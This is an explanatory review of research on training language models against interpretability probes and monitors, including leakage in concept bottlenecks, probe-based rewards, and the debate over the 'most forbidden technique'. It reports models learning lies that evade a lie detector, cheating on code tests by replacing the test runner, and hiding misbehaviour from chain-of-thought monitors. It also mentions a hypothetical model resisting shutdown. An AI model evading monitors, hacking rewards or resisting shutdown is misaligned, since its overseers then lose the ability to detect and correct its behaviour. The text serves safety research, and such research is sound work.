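Researchers can also train a network so that a probe's reading is correct, rather than low. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced networks that first predict named concepts and then compute the answer only from those predictions. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. In joint training, one loss penalizes errors in both the concepts and the answer.

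The bottleneck was supposed to ensure that the answer depended only on the concepts. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this by training knee X-ray networks with a single concept each. A model given the concept's true value typically erred by 0.59 to 0.80 in the severity grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained networks erred by 0.44 to 0.50. Even perfect prediction of the concept would have left a larger error, so the concept score must have carried other information about severity. Networks whose two halves were trained separately mostly had errors close to those of the model given true values.

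A score can hold this extra information because it is continuous, while the concept takes only a few values. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 may both mean "present", but a later layer can treat them differently. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) illustrates this with the task of predicting whether at least two of three independent facts are true. Predictions based on only two of the facts can't exceed an AUROC of 0.875, because the third decides every case in which the first two differ. A jointly trained network with concept scores for just two facts reached 0.999. Either score alone predicted the third fact with an AUROC of about 0.75.

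Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage without joint training. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. The true labels would have been no help, since both were "no" for every image, yet the second network was right 69 percent of the time. Each score depended on how much an image looked like a 4 or a 5, which helped to identify the digit. Neither adding spare dimensions for missing concepts nor making the concept representations uncorrelated prevented leakage.

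*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) still describes leakage as the most fundamental drawback of supervised concept learning. One remedy, proposed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), adds a loss for predicting each representation from its concept alone, which penalizes any other information stored there. An ordinary probe loss has no such term, so it measures only whether the concept can be read from the activations, regardless of what else they contain.

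### Toxicity probes in a language model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared the two uses of a probe's reading on the same problem. They had Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights and no alignment training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier, RoBERTa, labelled each response as toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 responses, using the model's average layer 20 activations while it was writing.

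In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments, with a penalty for the probe's toxicity reading:

$$\text{Loss}=\text{Loss}_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h)$$

The gradient passed through the frozen probe. Wehner and Fritz had in mind a developer who wants a model to learn from unfiltered social media posts without becoming more toxic.

For preference training they used direct preference optimisation (DPO). The original model wrote five responses to each prompt. The one with the lowest probe reading became the preferred response $y^+$, and the one with the highest became the rejected response $y^-$. For a prompt $x$, training then minimised

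$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The activations $h$ do not appear in this loss, so it contains no direct pressure to move them off the probe's direction. As a baseline, Wehner and Fritz let RoBERTa choose the preferred and rejected responses instead.

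They repeated each method with one probe and with ten. For DPO they averaged the ten readings, and for SFT they cycled through the probes during training. The table gives the share of toxic responses and the AUROC of three kinds of probe after training. The held-out probes existed before training but were not used in it.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
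|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23 percent of prompts. All three versions of DPO lowered this rate. SFT raised it, and the probe penalty prevented little of the increase. Neither method noticeably harmed the model's general ability to predict text.

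When SFT used one probe, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, while a fresh probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suggest that fine-tuning lowered all the readings but kept their order, so a new threshold would restore most of the accuracy. A uniform shift would explain why the AUROC fell so little, since AUROC depends only on the order. It can't explain the fresh probe's higher AUROC, so unless the difference is noise, the best direction for reading toxicity must also have changed slightly.

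A much stronger penalty did not clearly help. When Wehner and Fritz raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000 with ten probes, the toxicity rate fell from 0.37 to 0.34 if they cycled through the probes and rose from 0.36 to 0.38 if they averaged them. One would expect this if the model could satisfy the penalty without changing what it wrote.

Surprisingly, training on a probe's preferences preserved the probes better than training on the text classifier's preferences. Wehner and Fritz hypothesize that DPO has to maintain the features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. A simpler explanation for the training probes' survival is that no gradient passed through them, but this was also true in the baseline, so it doesn't explain the difference. The fresh probes' score of 0.770 in the baseline is also odd, because the older held-out probes scored 0.866 on the same model. A fresh linear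 probe could have found the same direction, so it probably had too little data or the scores are unreliable.

Using ten probes instead of one raised the held-out AUROC from 0.938 to 0.994 in DPO but made no useful difference in SFT. The probes were quite different, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Toxicity was evidently readable along many directions, so penalizing one left plenty of others. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if researchers can fit a fresh probe afterwards.

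Wehner and Fritz describe their metrics as noisy and ran each experiment with only one random seed. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is three responses. The fall from 0.23 to 0.14 is also less than two standard errors if the two sets of responses are independent. The comparison between DPO methods favours the baseline on toxicity, because they used RoBERTa both to select the baseline's training examples and to score the results. Most importantly, they could not tell whether DPO had removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the output.

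### Updating the probe during training

If a frozen probe fails because the activations move away from it, researchers can keep refitting the probe during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* updated the probe after every change to the network, using the same labelled texts but the network's current activations. The probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees during training. Unlike the frozen probe, the updated one made the network's answers much less harmful.

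The answers did not always improve in the way a developer would want. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of the selected models' responses, and many responses were broken text. A probe loss penalizes certain activations but doesn't specify a good answer.

Honesty training had cleaner results. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, using probes for dishonest text, and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16 linear probes, any one of which could flag a response. Its answers stayed coherent, and it performed about as well as before on general tests.

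Fresh linear probes could still detect harmful text in these networks, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. This counts as a success here because the researchers wanted to change the behaviour while keeping the concept visible to a monitor. Elazar and Goldberg treated a successful fresh classifier as a failure of training because they wanted to remove the attribute.

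### What a fresh probe can settle

Fresh probes, like all probes, can find information that the network doesn't use. In the Llama experiments, training against a frozen linear probe left the harmful behaviour in place, while training against an updated one greatly reduced it, yet fresh probes had an AUROC of 0.90 in both cases. The equal scores make sense because the researchers tested the probes on texts from an existing dataset, and a network can recognise harmful text that someone else wrote without being inclined to write any. Similarly, a fresh probe gave its highest readings to the word "bomb" in a harmless dessert recipe.

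A fresh probe can also miss information that is still in the activations. Suppose toxic examples have activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while non-toxic ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression finds no useful direction. But the product of the two numbers is positive only for the toxic examples, and later layers could compute it. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports a real case in chest X-rays, where nonlinear probes found demographic information that linear probes had missed. If more flexible probes also fail, that is stronger evidence that the information is gone, but no finite set of probes can rule out every encoding.

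To test whether the network uses what a fresh probe reads, researchers can perform an interchange intervention along the probe's direction between two similar prompts, only one of which leads to a toxic response. If the network uses that direction, the swap should change which prompt gets the toxic response. In the two-activation example with $c=-0.6$, a fresh probe can read the concept from either activation, but copying $h_1$ from a toxic input into a non-toxic one does not change the output, while copying $h_2$ makes it toxic.

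Making the same swaps in the original network would show how much training changed the direction's effect. Researchers should also swap all the activations in the layer, to check for the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described and to look for information that no probe has found. Amnesic probing, which deletes the direction instead, is a weaker test. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the direction may include features of the main task, and deleting those would change the behaviour too.

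Wehner and Fritz leave open whether the toxic reasoning is gone or only kept out of the output. To test this, researchers could record the trained model's activations at layer 20 and insert them into the original model, whose later layers would finish the response. A toxic response would suggest that the trained model's earlier layers still produce the basis for toxic content, and that training mainly changed what the later layers do with it. A clean response would suggest that the change happened by layer 20. The test works only if both models still encode information in roughly the same way, so researchers would first need to confirm that the swap preserves ordinary responses and correct for any constant shift from training.

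## Probe readings as a reward in reinforcement learning

Adding a probe's reading to the loss trains the network's activations directly. Reinforcement learning can instead use the reading to score text that the network has already written. Training then acts on what the network writes, and its activations change only as a result. This removes the easiest way to change the reading without changing the behaviour, but the network can still learn to write text for which the probe gives a wrong reading.

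### Weighting outputs by their reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model is a policy. For a prompt $x$, it gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the reward, in this case a probe's reading on the response. Training tries to raise the average reward, whose gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]}_{\text{output term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\,r_\theta(x,y)]}_{\text{activation term}}$$

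The output term makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The activation term changes the probe's reading on a given response, as a probe loss does. The usual policy-gradient estimator computes only the output term. It samples responses and treats the probe's reading on each one as a fixed number, so no gradient passes through the probe.

The two-activation network from the previous section shows the difference. Its probe reads $h_1$, which later layers ignore. Suppose the network writes toxic text half the time, with the log-odds set by a weight $a$. The reward is minus the probe's probability, which is −0.62 for toxic text and −0.38 for clean text. The output term for $a$ is about −0.06, so training makes toxic text less likely. The output term for the constant $c$ in $h_1$ is zero, because $c$ has no effect on what the network writes. The activation term for $c$ is about −0.235, nearly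 four times as large as the output term for $a$, so including it would mostly change the activations.

In a real network, most weights affect both the text and the activations, so the output term can shift the activations too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) measures this in a model trained with a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high reward through a flaw in how the task is scored). When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on hacked and honest responses, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 within 150 updates, whereas it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 when they did not. A refitted probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case.

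The comparison also included a setup in which the probe reads the activations of a frozen reference copy of the model as it processes the policy's text. The reward then depends only on the text, so the activation term is zero and a shift in the policy's own activations can't raise the reward. The original probe lost about as much accuracy in this setup as when it read the policy's activations without gradients, so some of the loss probably comes from ordinary changes during training rather than pressure on the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar finding, that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if no gradient passes through it.

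### Rewarding corrections of false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method.

They gave the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with access to web search, picked out the claims in those answers and checked them. Prasad and colleagues then trained four probes to reproduce its judgements from Gemma's activations:

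- A localization probe finds the claims in the text.
- A classification probe estimates whether a claim is false.
- A retraction probe estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws a false claim.
- A correction probe estimates whether a correction replaces the false claim with a true one.

When the classification probe flags a claim, the policy maintains, retracts or corrects it in a separate context and writes the new text. The reward for a retraction or correction is the matching probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model assigns by reading the text. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

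After 360 steps, the system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model when the probes ran as the model wrote and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. By itself, the trained model hallucinated only 10 percent less. Another 35 points came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from resolving individual false claims. Much of the gain didn't need reinforcement learning, since the original model hallucinated about 31 percent less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

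The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so its 10 percent figure did not come from saying less. Its scores on standard tests were also similar, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among 32 attempts. The chosen attempts resolved essentially the same share of false claims as when the probes ran on the original model's activations. They used one training seed. Goodfire concludes in its website account, *Features as Rewards*, that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations.

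That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Because the probes read a frozen copy during training, changing the policy's representations could not have earned any reward. The experiment shows that the probes survived this kind of training, but it didn't test which of the two kinds of change training would favor if both could earn reward.

Training could still have produced text that scored well on the frozen probes without fixing the false claims. Gemini's grades are evidence against this, because the share of successful corrections and retractions rose during training. But Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so its grades would not reveal an error it shared with the probes. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that more optimisation might eventually lead the policy to evade the probes, and Goodfire describes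 the result as only a first data point.

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

Prasad and colleagues rewarded the behaviour they wanted. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a harder case, in which an undetected lie earns more reward than the truth.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background information. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

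The imagined developer relies on cheap labellers who prefer the lies unless a detector alerts them. The detector is a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 5 percent of the data. To simulate the labellers, Cundy and Gleave gave truthful answers a reward of 1, undetected lies 2 and detected lies −1. They then sampled preferences that favoured the answer with the higher reward. They used the detector only for this labelling.

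They trained some models with DPO on the resulting preferences and others with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. A separate model trained on the same preferences provided the rewards for GRPO. The table gives three examples.

| Training method | Lies detected during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
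|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying increased abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about 75 percent of lies, and the trained models then lied more than 85 percent of the time. With DPO, lying increased gradually and stayed below 25 percent for realistic detectors.

The rewards alone don't explain why GRPO switched at such a high detection rate. If the detector catches a typical lie with probability $d$, lying earns an average of

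$$2(1-d)-d=2-3d$$

which is less than the reward of 1 for the truth whenever $d$ is above one third. A model that told typical lies would therefore have done better by being honest, even when the detector caught only 57 percent of them. The GRPO models must have learned to tell lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that these models evaded it with very high probability.

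Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. GRPO samples responses from the policy during training, so the policy can learn which ones receive the highest reward. DPO uses a single fixed pair of responses for each prompt, so the policy can learn a general preference for lying but has little chance to learn which lies pass. GRPO also generally led to more deception when the reward model was trained on the true reward values, which supports this explanation because those values gave the policy better information about what the detector missed.

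In all of these experiments, no gradient passed through the detector and the reward did not depend on the policy's activations. This indirect pressure was still enough to teach the policy to evade the detector through its text alone. The evasion was incomplete, because many answers from the model that lied 93 percent of the time had higher detector readings than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of its lies but also produced more false alarms.

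### Errors that training can find

A detector's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the responses that training will favour. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. The model received a reward of 3.0 if its code passed a set of tests and 0.5 if the code compiled. It could also cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. Wong and colleagues added a penalty whenever a probe flagged a response, and trained each version with ten random seeds.

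With a probe fitted to data from other tasks, the models still learned to cheat in most runs, and they ended up slightly worse at coding than before training. In the group's 2025 experiments, a probe penalty had prevented cheating in all three runs, but that probe had been trained on examples of this particular hack. In 2026, a probe fitted to such examples again suppressed cheating, so the type of training data explains at least part of the difference between the results.

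Wong and colleagues also found that cheating at first got past the probe because of errors the probe would have made on the original model's activations too. After cheating had become common, the activations also drifted. For the same text, the probe's reading averaged 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier work had suggested that a reward penalty alone would not cause this drift. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would have stopped the drift from helping the policy, but would not have fixed the errors that let cheating spread.

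Wong and colleagues fitted one probe to examples of the hack from three training runs without a monitor. When they repeated those runs with the probe penalty, the model did not learn to cheat in any of them, and the average drift in the probe's readings was zero. In seven runs with new seeds, the penalty also suppressed cheating, but the readings drifted by −0.32. A probe can therefore prevent a behaviour during training and still become a less reliable monitor.

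To separate the effect of a monitor's accuracy from that of its error pattern, they built artificial monitors that returned the correct label but sometimes flipped it at random. Monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy did at least as well as real probes and text-based judges that were equally or more accurate before training. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because nothing about a response predicts them. A real probe makes similar mistakes on similar responses, and reinforcement learning can make those responses more common.

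### When the honest response pays

Random errors also make it possible to calculate when cheating pays. Let $s$ be the share of honest attempts that solve the problem, $d$ the share of cheating responses that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. With a penalty of 3.0, which cancels the reward for passing the tests, the average rewards are

$$\text{honest attempt: }0.5+3s-3f,\qquad \text{cheating: }3.5-3d$$

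If the monitor is 90 percent accurate and the model solves 35 percent of the problems, an honest attempt earns 1.25 and cheating earns 0.8, which matches the figures Wong and colleagues give. An honest attempt earns more whenever the success rate $s$ is above $1-d+f$, which is 20 percent here. If the monitor is only 70 percent accurate, the threshold rises to 60 percent, so a model that solves 35 percent of the problems would earn more by cheating.

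A monitor that is good enough for easy problems can therefore be too weak for hard ones. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduced cheating with and without a monitor. Easier problems raise the average reward for honest work. They also give the policy more successful honest responses to learn from, which helps because the output term can only reinforce responses that the policy produces.

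The work on hallucinations met this condition. Even before training, Gemma sometimes wrote good corrections and retractions, and using the probes to choose among more of its attempts increased the share of false claims it resolved, so the policy could earn a high reward without discovering an unfamiliar behaviour.

Wong and colleagues found that more frequent or severe penalties suppressed cheating more but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor, because the monitor came to dominate the reward. They applied their findings to two other tasks, in which the model could earn rewards by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis or by adding invented facts to a biography. Some of the improved designs reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

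### How far the policy may move

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. For a fixed reward, the best policy has the form

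$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that an undetected lie gets a reward 1 higher than the truth, and that the reference model tells such a lie with odds of one in a million. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies these odds by about 22,000 and lies about 2 percent of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.05, it multiplies them by about 485 million and lies almost always. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the example shows how a modest change in the penalty can greatly change how often the model lies.

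Cundy and Gleave found a similar dependence. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, the share of deceptive answers approached zero as they raised $\beta$, but when $\beta$ was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. With a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies, $\beta$ made much less difference. A strong penalty helps only if the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave started from a model that its developers had already trained for honesty. They doubt that this protection would be practical for the most advanced systems, because developers of reasoning models tend to use ever smaller values of $\beta$.

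*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student report for a Stanford course, describes a collapse under a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). Yeung and Ramaswamy used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on arithmetic puzzles that ask for an equation combining given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Using this probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

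Using the same probe as the only reward had the opposite effect. The table follows one training run.

| Training step | Average probe reading | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% | 0 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2% | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% | 0.23 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% | 0.26 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% | 0.37 |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe's reading approached its maximum. The probe had learned features that usually accompanied correct answers but didn't make them correct, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Stopping after 20 steps would have avoided the damage, but the probe's reading kept rising, so it couldn't be used to tell when to stop. The students could see the drop in accuracy only because a program could check every answer.

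Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training on the probe had made the network use the probe's direction. Before this training, adding the probe's direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random one. After it, at one strength, accuracy was 25.3 percent with the probe's direction and 17.0 percent with a random direction. They conclude that training had given the probe's direction a causal role. But the test used only about 100 prompts, and at twice the strength accuracy was higher with the random direction, so the difference could easily be noise.

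As a safer alternative, they propose using the probe as a baseline, which is a number that training subtracts from each reward to make the gradient less noisy. If the exact checker gives response $i$ a reward of $r_i$, and $v_j$ is the probe's reading on response $j$ in a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the adjusted reward is

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j$$

The baseline leaves out the reading on response $i$, so it is the same whatever that response turns out to be. Call it $b$. Its average contribution to the gradient is

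$$b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The probe therefore can't change what training aims for, although a poor baseline could make the gradient noisier. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this method but never ran the comparison, so its safety rests on this argument and not on an experiment.

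The students also trained two other versions. One multiplied the probe's reading by the checker's score, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. The other sampled eight responses and trained on only the four with the highest readings, using the checker's score as the reward. On new puzzles, the models' first answers were correct 61.1 and 59.8 percent of the time, respectively, compared with 58.3 percent after training with the checker alone. Neither gain was statistically significant in the students' more cautious analysis, which used one response per puzzle.

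Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute these results to how much gradient access the policy has to the probe. However, no gradient passed through the probe even in the run that collapsed. Both versions that avoided collapse also kept the exact checker in the reward, so the checker may have prevented collapse. Open-ended tasks, such as giving the factual answers that Prasad and colleagues studied, have no exact checker that is easy to run.

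## The dispute over keeping interpretability out of training

When no exact checker exists, developers need another way to find out whether a trained model behaves well for the right reasons. Interpretability tools are one of the few candidates. Some researchers want to use them only to examine models, while others think they could do more good as part of training.

### The held-out test

The argument against training on interpretability tools is that they serve as a test set, so they should be kept out of training like any other held-out data. A low reading from a deception detector is evidence that the model isn't deceptive if training never depended on the detector. But if training rewarded low readings, we should expect one whether or not the model is deceptive.

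Critics call training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique", a name taken from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2025 post *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and not on any technique for analysing how it produced that output. Developers use those techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, he says, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. He quotes a 2022 warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

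Zvi was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which studies the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The paper found that penalising signs of misbehaviour in this text can teach models to hide their intentions while they continue to misbehave. Applying this result to activations is an analogy, and the probe experiments give it mixed support. The frozen probe on Llama stopped flagging harmful text while the answers stayed harmful, but the probes used to reward Gemma's corrections still worked after training.

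The rule is also hard to apply strictly. Zvi counts any use of a monitor that affects a model as optimisation pressure, even if no reward depends on it. OpenAI's researchers likewise acknowledge that repairing only the flawed tasks a monitor exposes may push the model towards cheating that the monitor misses, although they had found no evidence of this.

A test is useless if nobody may act on its results, so the amount of pressure those results put on the model has to matter. Using a test to choose one of eight finished models takes at most three bits of information from it, since three yes-or-no answers can identify one of eight. A probe that flags or clears each of 100,000 responses during training can supply up to 100,000 bits. Far fewer will affect the weights, but the difference is large enough to justify treating the two uses differently.

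### One detector or many

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that researchers should study training on internals before ruling it out. He does not claim that developers should already use it on their most advanced models. He reasons that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want, such as the scores that people or programs give to a model's outputs. Those scores are imperfect too, so whether internals are a worse target is an empirical question. Internals might also help developers specify things that outputs can't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

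Critics in the same discussion replied that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations behind it. But if the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may only have become harder to read, and the developer has nothing further back to examine. The developer would need a detector known to be uncompromised.

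Nanda replies that a model's internals can be measured in many ways. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes might work, as might an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept could also fail while probes for other concepts still work. He also doubts that developers have a reliable test to lose, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. He considers the use of interpretability experimental in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes its evaluations as including tools from mechanistic interpretability for the first time.

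Other detectors help only if they still work after training against one of them. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks until a probe flags none of them, and 80 are honest and 20 are deceptive. A second tool never flags honest networks and catches 90 percent of deceptive ones that nobody has trained against a detector. If evading the probe doesn't affect a network's chance of evading the second tool, two of the 20 deceptive networks pass, and about 98 percent of the networks that pass are honest.

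But suppose that whatever hid these networks from the probe also hides 15 of them from the second tool. Then at most 84 percent of the networks that pass are honest, only slightly more than the 80 percent before the second test. These figures are invented, but they show why the second tool's record on ordinary networks isn't enough. To learn whether the tools miss the same networks, researchers could train deceptive networks to evade the probe and then run the second tool on them.

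The experiments on fresh probes support part of Nanda's answer, since linear probes fitted after training could often still read the concept. But a fresh probe may read information that the network doesn't use, so the probes' success doesn't show that anyone could still detect the behaviour.

### Does refitting make it worse?

Nanda worries less about a frozen probe than about one that developers refit during training, for example every 100 steps. After training on a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new one that works. Repeated refitting creates pressure to make the concept unreadable by any probe. He also expects refitting to make the training more effective, so freezing the probe may be safer but less effective.

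The network with two activations shows why these effects go together. Its probe reads $h_1=c+ut$, where $t$ is 1 for toxic text and 0 otherwise, and lowering $c$ is enough to get past a frozen threshold. Suppose the developer keeps moving the threshold to the midpoint between toxic and non-toxic examples. The reading for toxic text is then

$$(c+u)-\left(c+\frac{u}{2}\right)=\frac{u}{2}$$

which doesn't depend on $c$. The cheap escape is gone, and training has to reduce $u$. If the developer then refits the probe to $h_2$, training has to reduce the difference there too. What remains is either to drop the concept or to encode it in a form that linear probes can't read.

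One participant objected that refitting should not change a developer's willingness to take the risk. If training only moves the information to where a new probe can find it, the odds in the next round may be much the same, so a developer who accepted the risk once has no obvious reason to refuse it the next time. Nanda replied that repeating the process will eventually break the ability to probe. This could be true even if the odds stay constant. If each round had an independent 2 percent chance of moving the information out of reach, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds would be about 87 percent.

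The available experiments count against the claim that refitting quickly destroys readability. When researchers trained language models against a probe that they updated after every step, fresh linear probes still detected harmful text about as well as before. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary also kept learning throughout training, and a fresh classifier could still recover some information about race. These results don't show what would happen with larger models or much longer training.

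A similar disagreement concerns reinforcement learning, where a critic suggested that using a probe only as a reward could be worse than passing gradients through it, because the model might learn to avoid probes in general. In the reward-hacking experiment that compared the two methods, the original probe lost much more accuracy when gradients passed through it, and a refitted probe worked well with both.

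One reply in that exchange was that reward models already resemble probes, since they apply a linear function to a network's last layer, and that using them has not ruined interpretability. A reward model is usually a separate network with fixed weights, so the closest comparison is to a probe run on a frozen copy.

### The cost of hiding

Nanda expects the result to depend on what else the network can do to satisfy the training objective. Let $E$ be the increase in ordinary loss if the network evades the tool, and $A$ the increase if it gives up the unwanted behaviour. Training against the tool is more likely to work when

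$$A<E$$

If the network can't do its task well without the unwanted behaviour, $A$ is large and the tool has to be very hard to evade. If another solution works almost as well, a weaker tool may be enough. Nanda cites his own work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes directions for unwanted concepts from the activations during training so that the network learns to do without them. He says the method works to some extent.

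Others make the related argument that how easily a model can evade a probe depends on how deep a feature the probe captures. Suppose a model resists being shut down because staying switched on helps it achieve almost any goal. Giving up this behaviour would make its goals harder to achieve, while evading a linear probe might take only a small change. A method that captured a structure the model needed for reasoning would be harder to evade, because hiding the structure would also damage the reasoning. On this view, anyone who trains on a tool should be able to explain why the features it detects will withstand optimisation better than the misbehaviour will.

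In the network with two activations, $E$ is zero for a probe on $h_1$ because later layers ignore $h_1$. Those layers do use $h_2$, so hiding from a probe on $h_2$ would require changing them too. An interchange intervention along the probe's direction can distinguish these cases before training. But it can't show how easily the network could learn another encoding, so passing this test doesn't establish that $E$ is large.

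### Goodfire's selective learning

Goodfire wants to choose what a network learns from each example instead of penalising it for having learned the wrong thing. It calls this approach intentional design and says the main principle is not to fight gradient descent.

In its example, a language model learns from text that solves simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training improves the model's maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and researchers can label them. If $g_t$ is the gradient with respect to the activations at token $t$, $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_{i,t}$ is its strength there, Goodfire scores the feature by

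$$s_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{i,t}\,(f_i\cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. This score indicates how the example would affect that feature. A developer could then accept the changes related to maths and reject those related to pirate speech.

Goodfire says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the training text still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire also says other algorithms can make the selection. It cites gradient routing as one of its inspirations, a method that confines chosen updates to particular parts of a network.

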